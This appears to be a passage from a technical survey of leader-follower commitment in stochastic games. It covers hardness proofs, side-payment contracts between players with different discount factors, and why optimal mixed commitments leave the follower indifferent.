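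A constrained decision process can express this exact target, because its policy must earn at least a given reward and stay within a budget. If every move uses as much of the budget as it earns in reward, and both limits are 21, the total must be exactly 21.

The last step adds a follower, who may refuse to play. If the follower refuses, the leader gets 20 and the follower gets 0. If the follower accepts, the leader travels alone, and the follower receives 7 minus the cost of the move at each step, which adds up to 21 minus the total cost. The follower would refuse any plan that costs more than 21. The leader can therefore get 21 only with a plan that visits every point once.

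In the example, going from B to C and back is worth 24, but the follower refuses because it would lose 3. The leader then gets 20. Going to A and back is worth 9, and the follower accepts. The best deterministic plan therefore earns 20.

For games that never end, the proof uses the problem of finding a round trip through all n points. The leader earns 1 on each departure from the starting point, with a discount factor of 1/2. A deterministic leader without memory repeats one loop forever, and a loop of k moves is worth 1/(1 − 2^(−k)), so the value determines the loop's length.

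The proof requires a deterministic leader. Suppose the leader in the example goes from B to C with probability 0.8 and to A otherwise. The average total is then 4 + 13 + 4 = 21. The follower breaks even and accepts, because ties are broken in the leader's favour, even though no route starting at B visits each point exactly once. Linear programming finds such randomised policies efficiently in constrained decision processes, so this proof does not establish hardness for a leader who may randomise. The 2012 hardness results of Letchford and colleagues also cover leaders with memory.

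In a one-shot game, the leader's problem can be solved with one linear program per follower action, which takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table. But a stochastic game's table has a row for every complete plan, so it can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

### Different discount factors

Bahmani and colleagues found that the problem is much easier if a patient leader can pay an impatient follower. They study games in which the players take turns and every payment to one comes from the other, but the leader has the higher discount factor.

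In one of their games, the follower can stay in a state where nobody pays anything, or move to the leader's state. There the leader either pays the follower 1 and returns play to the follower, or collects 1 at that stage and every later one. The leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.1.

If the leader always collected, the follower would stay and the leader would get nothing. Without side payments, the leader's best commitment is to pay and return play with probability 10/19. The follower then expects 0 whether it moves or stays, and the leader gets about 6.6. With side payments, the leader can pay the follower 1/9 at the start and always collect afterwards. The payment covers the impatient follower's expected loss, and the leader gets 8.89.

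The payment comes with a contract, which the follower must accept or reject as a whole before the first move. A follower who rejects it is guaranteed only the value of an ordinary zero-sum game with the follower's own discount factor. The leader therefore has to satisfy one constraint at the start, instead of giving the follower a reason to comply at every stage.

The leader should pay everything at the start, because a payment of 1 after k stages costs the leader 0.9^k in present value but is worth only 0.1^k to the follower.

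Sometimes the leader can reduce the payment by making concessions during play. Suppose a concession at stage k gains the follower g and costs the leader c, both valued at that stage. With discount factors α for the leader and β for the follower, it saves β^k g in payment and costs α^k c. It is therefore worthwhile only while

(α/β)^k < g/c.

If g/c never exceeds 100, concessions can occur only in the first three stages when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.1, and only in the first 49 when they are 0.55 and 0.50. After those stages, both players follow the stationary plan that is best for the leader.

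During these early stages the leader needs only a counting policy, which depends on the current state and the number of stages played. A linear program with a variable for each stage, state and action finds this policy. If the two discount factors are not too close, computing the whole contract is then no harder than solving an ordinary discounted game with alternating moves. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for solving such games in general, but the problem is in UP ∩ co-UP, a class inside both NP and co-NP.

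The problem stays hard if the leader can't pay or can't count:

| | Stationary policies | Counting policies |
|---|---|---|
| With a payment and a contract | NP-hard | No harder than an ordinary discounted game, if the discount factors are far enough apart |
| Without payments | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The proof for the bottom row encodes a logical formula in a game where the follower first chooses between two branches. The leader gets 7.28 if the formula has a solution and a negative payoff otherwise. Counting stages doesn't help the leader, who makes the decisive choices after exactly two stages in both branches.

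This hardness depends on a tie. The follower takes the branch the leader wants only if both branches are worth exactly 0 to the follower. Bahmani and colleagues point out that a payment of 0.02 would persuade the follower regardless of the formula and leave the leader with 8.88.

They also ran their algorithm on games far larger than those in the credible-set tests. It solved a pursuit game with 209,307 states in under nine minutes, even with discount factors of 0.55 and 0.50. With the same factors, it exceeded the ten-minute limit on two robot-navigation games, where the leader had to plan 35 stages of possible concessions. These run times are for the version with contracts, so they don't show that ordinary commitment is feasible at this scale.

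### Why good mixed commitments sit on a tie

The leader's best plans in the centipede game and in the game without side payments both leave the follower exactly indifferent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen proved in *Pure or Unstable* (2026) that this is the normal case in one-shot games whenever the leader needs to randomise.

Here, a commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has exactly one best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. If only the leader's payoffs are random, a mixed best commitment is still unstable, but a pure one may be stable or unstable.

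The leader's mixes to which a given follower action is a best response form a shape with flat sides. The leader's payoff is linear within this shape, so the best mix is at a corner. A corner that isn't a pure action of the leader borders the region of another follower action, so the follower is indifferent there. The leader would be indifferent too only if two averages of random payoffs were equal, which has probability 0.

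In the leader-follower matrix from the first section, the corner is the even mix of U and D, where the leader gets 3.5 or 1.5 depending on the follower's reply. The result does not apply to zero-sum games because once the follower's payoffs are fixed, the leader's are no longer random.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that the possible loss from a tie is rarely tiny. Suppose the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W. Then the probability that the best commitment is mixed and a tie could lower the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends on the number of actions.

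In the original four-move centipede game, a leader who stops at move 3 with probability exactly 2/3 gets 8/3 or 0, depending on how the follower breaks the tie. Any higher probability, even 0.667, gives the leader 0, while rounding down to 0.666 reduces the 8/3 payoff by less than 0.001.

The leader can secure a margin of safety by stopping with probability (2 − δ)/3, which makes going on better for the follower by δ and lowers the leader's payoff by δ/3. A margin of 0.3 lowers the payoff by only 0.1. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already shown that in almost all one-shot games, the leader can secure nearly the full value by shifting the mix slightly, however the follower breaks ties. Bulinski and colleagues add that if the shift is too small, the leader is still exposed to a follower who makes small mistakes. They recommend planning for the worst of the follower's nearly optimal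 responses.

The credible-set tests include commitments that work with and without a tie. In the six-stage centipede game, the leader's value of 4.67 depends on the follower continuing at move 4, where the follower is indifferent between continuing and stopping. If the follower stopped there, the leader would get only 2. In the matching game, the leader can threaten certain punishment, so the follower strictly prefers to comply.

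### From one stage to many

The theorem covers finite one-shot games. Listing complete plans turns a finite game with many stages into a one-shot table, but the entries are not independent random numbers. In the centipede game, every follower plan gives the same payoffs if the leader stops at move 1, so a whole row repeats one pair of numbers. Such tables have probability 0 under the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

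Its conclusion can fail when there are several stages. In Conitzer's counterexample with M = 100, ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a leader who remembers the follower's action can punish L with probability 1/2. The follower gains 1 from L but expects to lose 45, so R is strictly better. This commitment is mixed, stable and optimal. Any punishment probability above 1/90 is equally good for the leader, because the follower then plays R and the punishment never happens.

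Ties become dangerous when the randomisation affects what actually happens, as in the centipede game and the endless game with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1. In the endless game, if the leader pays and returns play with probability 0.53, slightly more than 10/19, the leader gets 6.58. At 0.52, the follower stays put and the leader gets 0.

A similar theorem for stationary policies in endless games would have to fix the starting state because, as Kudo and Akimoto note, there may be no policy that is best from every state.
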